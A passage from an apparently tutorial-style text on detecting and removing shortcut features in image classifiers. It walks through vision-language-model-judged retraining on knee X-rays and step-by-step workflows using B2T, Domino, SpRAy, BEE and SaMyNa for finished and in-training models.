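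4. Give the image, the regions and a short description of the class to a vision-language model, which explains whether each region is relevant. A second prompt turns this into a yes or no for each region.
5. Continue training with a penalty for relying on the irrelevant regions.

With g_i for the gradient of the summed log-probabilities at pixel i, and A_i equal to 1 in irrelevant regions and 0 elsewhere, training minimises

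loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ_i (A_i g_i)²

A person writes one description per class instead of marking every image. The method also works when the classifier has made no errors, because it starts from confident predictions. In a set of knee X-rays where a hospital tag mostly appeared on healthy knees, the tag was in 56% of the images with the most confident predictions, 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of those with the least confident predictions. The most confident predictions are therefore a good place to look for this kind of shortcut if you want to inspect only a few dozen heatmaps.

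On the knee X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 20 with GPT-5. It rose by 9 points with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, even though only 42% of the regions that model rejected contained part of the tag. Since even poor judgements can improve the classifier, the improvement is weak evidence that a particular judgement was right. Training on equally sized groups raised worst-group accuracy even more, but it needs group labels and considerably reduced overall accuracy.

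Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a data science background to check the results. The participants agreed with the selected regions in 88% of cases and preferred the maps after retraining in 86%. This preference is to be expected, since the retraining directly penalises gradients in the rejected regions. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the classifier changed.

The method works best when the class and the spurious feature occupy different parts of the image. It would suit Waterbirds, but it is harder to apply to faces, where the same region can show both age and gender. The model's comments also describe one image at a time, so to get a class-level explanation you would have to collect the comments on rejected regions and count which features recur.

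### A finished model with many errors

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 240 of 800 held-out waterbird images. B2T is a good first choice here because those 240 images already contain the information you need for debugging, and B2T gives its result in words.

1. Set aside images with wrong labels, then divide the rest into one half for finding explanations and another for checking them.
2. Caption the missed images in the first half and extract keywords. Even with the slowest captioner that Kim and colleagues tried, 120 captions take less than four minutes. Ignore keywords that occur in fewer than five captions.
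3. In the second half, compare the error rates of images that do and don't fit each keyword.
4. Run Domino on the images that fit none of the confirmed keywords. Have two people name each slice separately, and check both names if they disagree. Johnson and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to consider a wider range of possible errors.
5. Edit each feature that passes the comparison into and out of some images, and count how many predictions change.

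The second half might look like this:

| Images | Number | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a forest | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Blurred, not in a forest | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All others | 260 | 20 | 8% |

It is reasonable to stop when no keyword or slice with at least 20 images in the last row has an error rate more than 10 percentage points above that row's average. The other 20 errors may each have a different cause, and a method that looks for patterns will find some in them anyway. If the error rate in the last row is still high and neither captions nor slices explain it, SpRAy is worth trying before stopping, because captions rarely mention things like copyright notices or padding.

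### A finished model with almost no errors

If the classifier misses only two of 400 waterbirds, caption and slice methods have almost no errors to analyze. The count may be low because your images contain no waterbirds on land. You then need to find possible causes of failure without using errors, and create images that would reveal them.

1. Run BEE on the training images to get a list of likely shortcuts. It explains a linear layer on top of CLIP rather than your classifier, so treat its concepts as suspicions.
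2. Run SpRAy on the classifier's most confident images to look for tags, borders and similar features.
3. Write down the ten most plausible candidates from both lists before testing any of them.
4. For each candidate, take 100 correctly classified images that lack it and edit it in. Make a dummy edit of the same images too.
5. Count how many predictions change in each set.

If forest edits change 45 of the 100 predictions and dummy edits change 4, you have found a fault. You can then caption the newly misclassified images to find out whether bamboo has a stronger effect than other trees.

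If editing a candidate feature changes none of the 100 predictions, the true rate of change is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one change in about 95% of such tests. Once you have tested every candidate on the list, you can stop and report which features you tested and how large an effect you could have missed, but not that the classifier has no shortcuts. If you can't edit a feature cleanly, a TCAV score is the next best test, provided you compare it with the score of a classifier that you have good reason to think is sound.

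### A model in training, with no validation set

SaMyNa suits this case because it takes its errors from the training images.

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch and record the classifier's probabilities for all training images.
2. For each epoch, add up SaMyNa's distances for the misclassified images and divide by the total number of training images. Wait until this value has fallen for two epochs in a row.
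3. Return to the checkpoint where it was highest. Look at its most confident errors and remove wrong labels.
4. Run SaMyNa's captioning and ranking steps on that checkpoint, and select the keywords that don't belong to the class.
5. Collect about 100 new photographs of the class and make an edited copy of each with the suspected feature. Don't use training images for this, because the classifier may recognise a bird it has memorised whatever the background.
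6. Run the current checkpoint and each later one on the same pairs of photographs.

Suppose forest edits change 60 of the 100 predictions at the first checkpoint you test, and dummy edits change 8. If forest edits change 30 and then 9 at the next two checkpoints, ending close to the dummy result, training is already removing the shortcut, and you can stop testing and let the run continue. If they change 58 and then 55, more training is unlikely to help, so it makes sense to stop the run and add images of waterbirds in forests to the training data.

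A run may also have no epoch with enough errors to caption. If a class has fewer than about ten errors, SaMyNa's keywords could come from one or two photographs. You can then take the candidates from BEE instead, ideally from a list you prepared before the run, and start at the fifth step.
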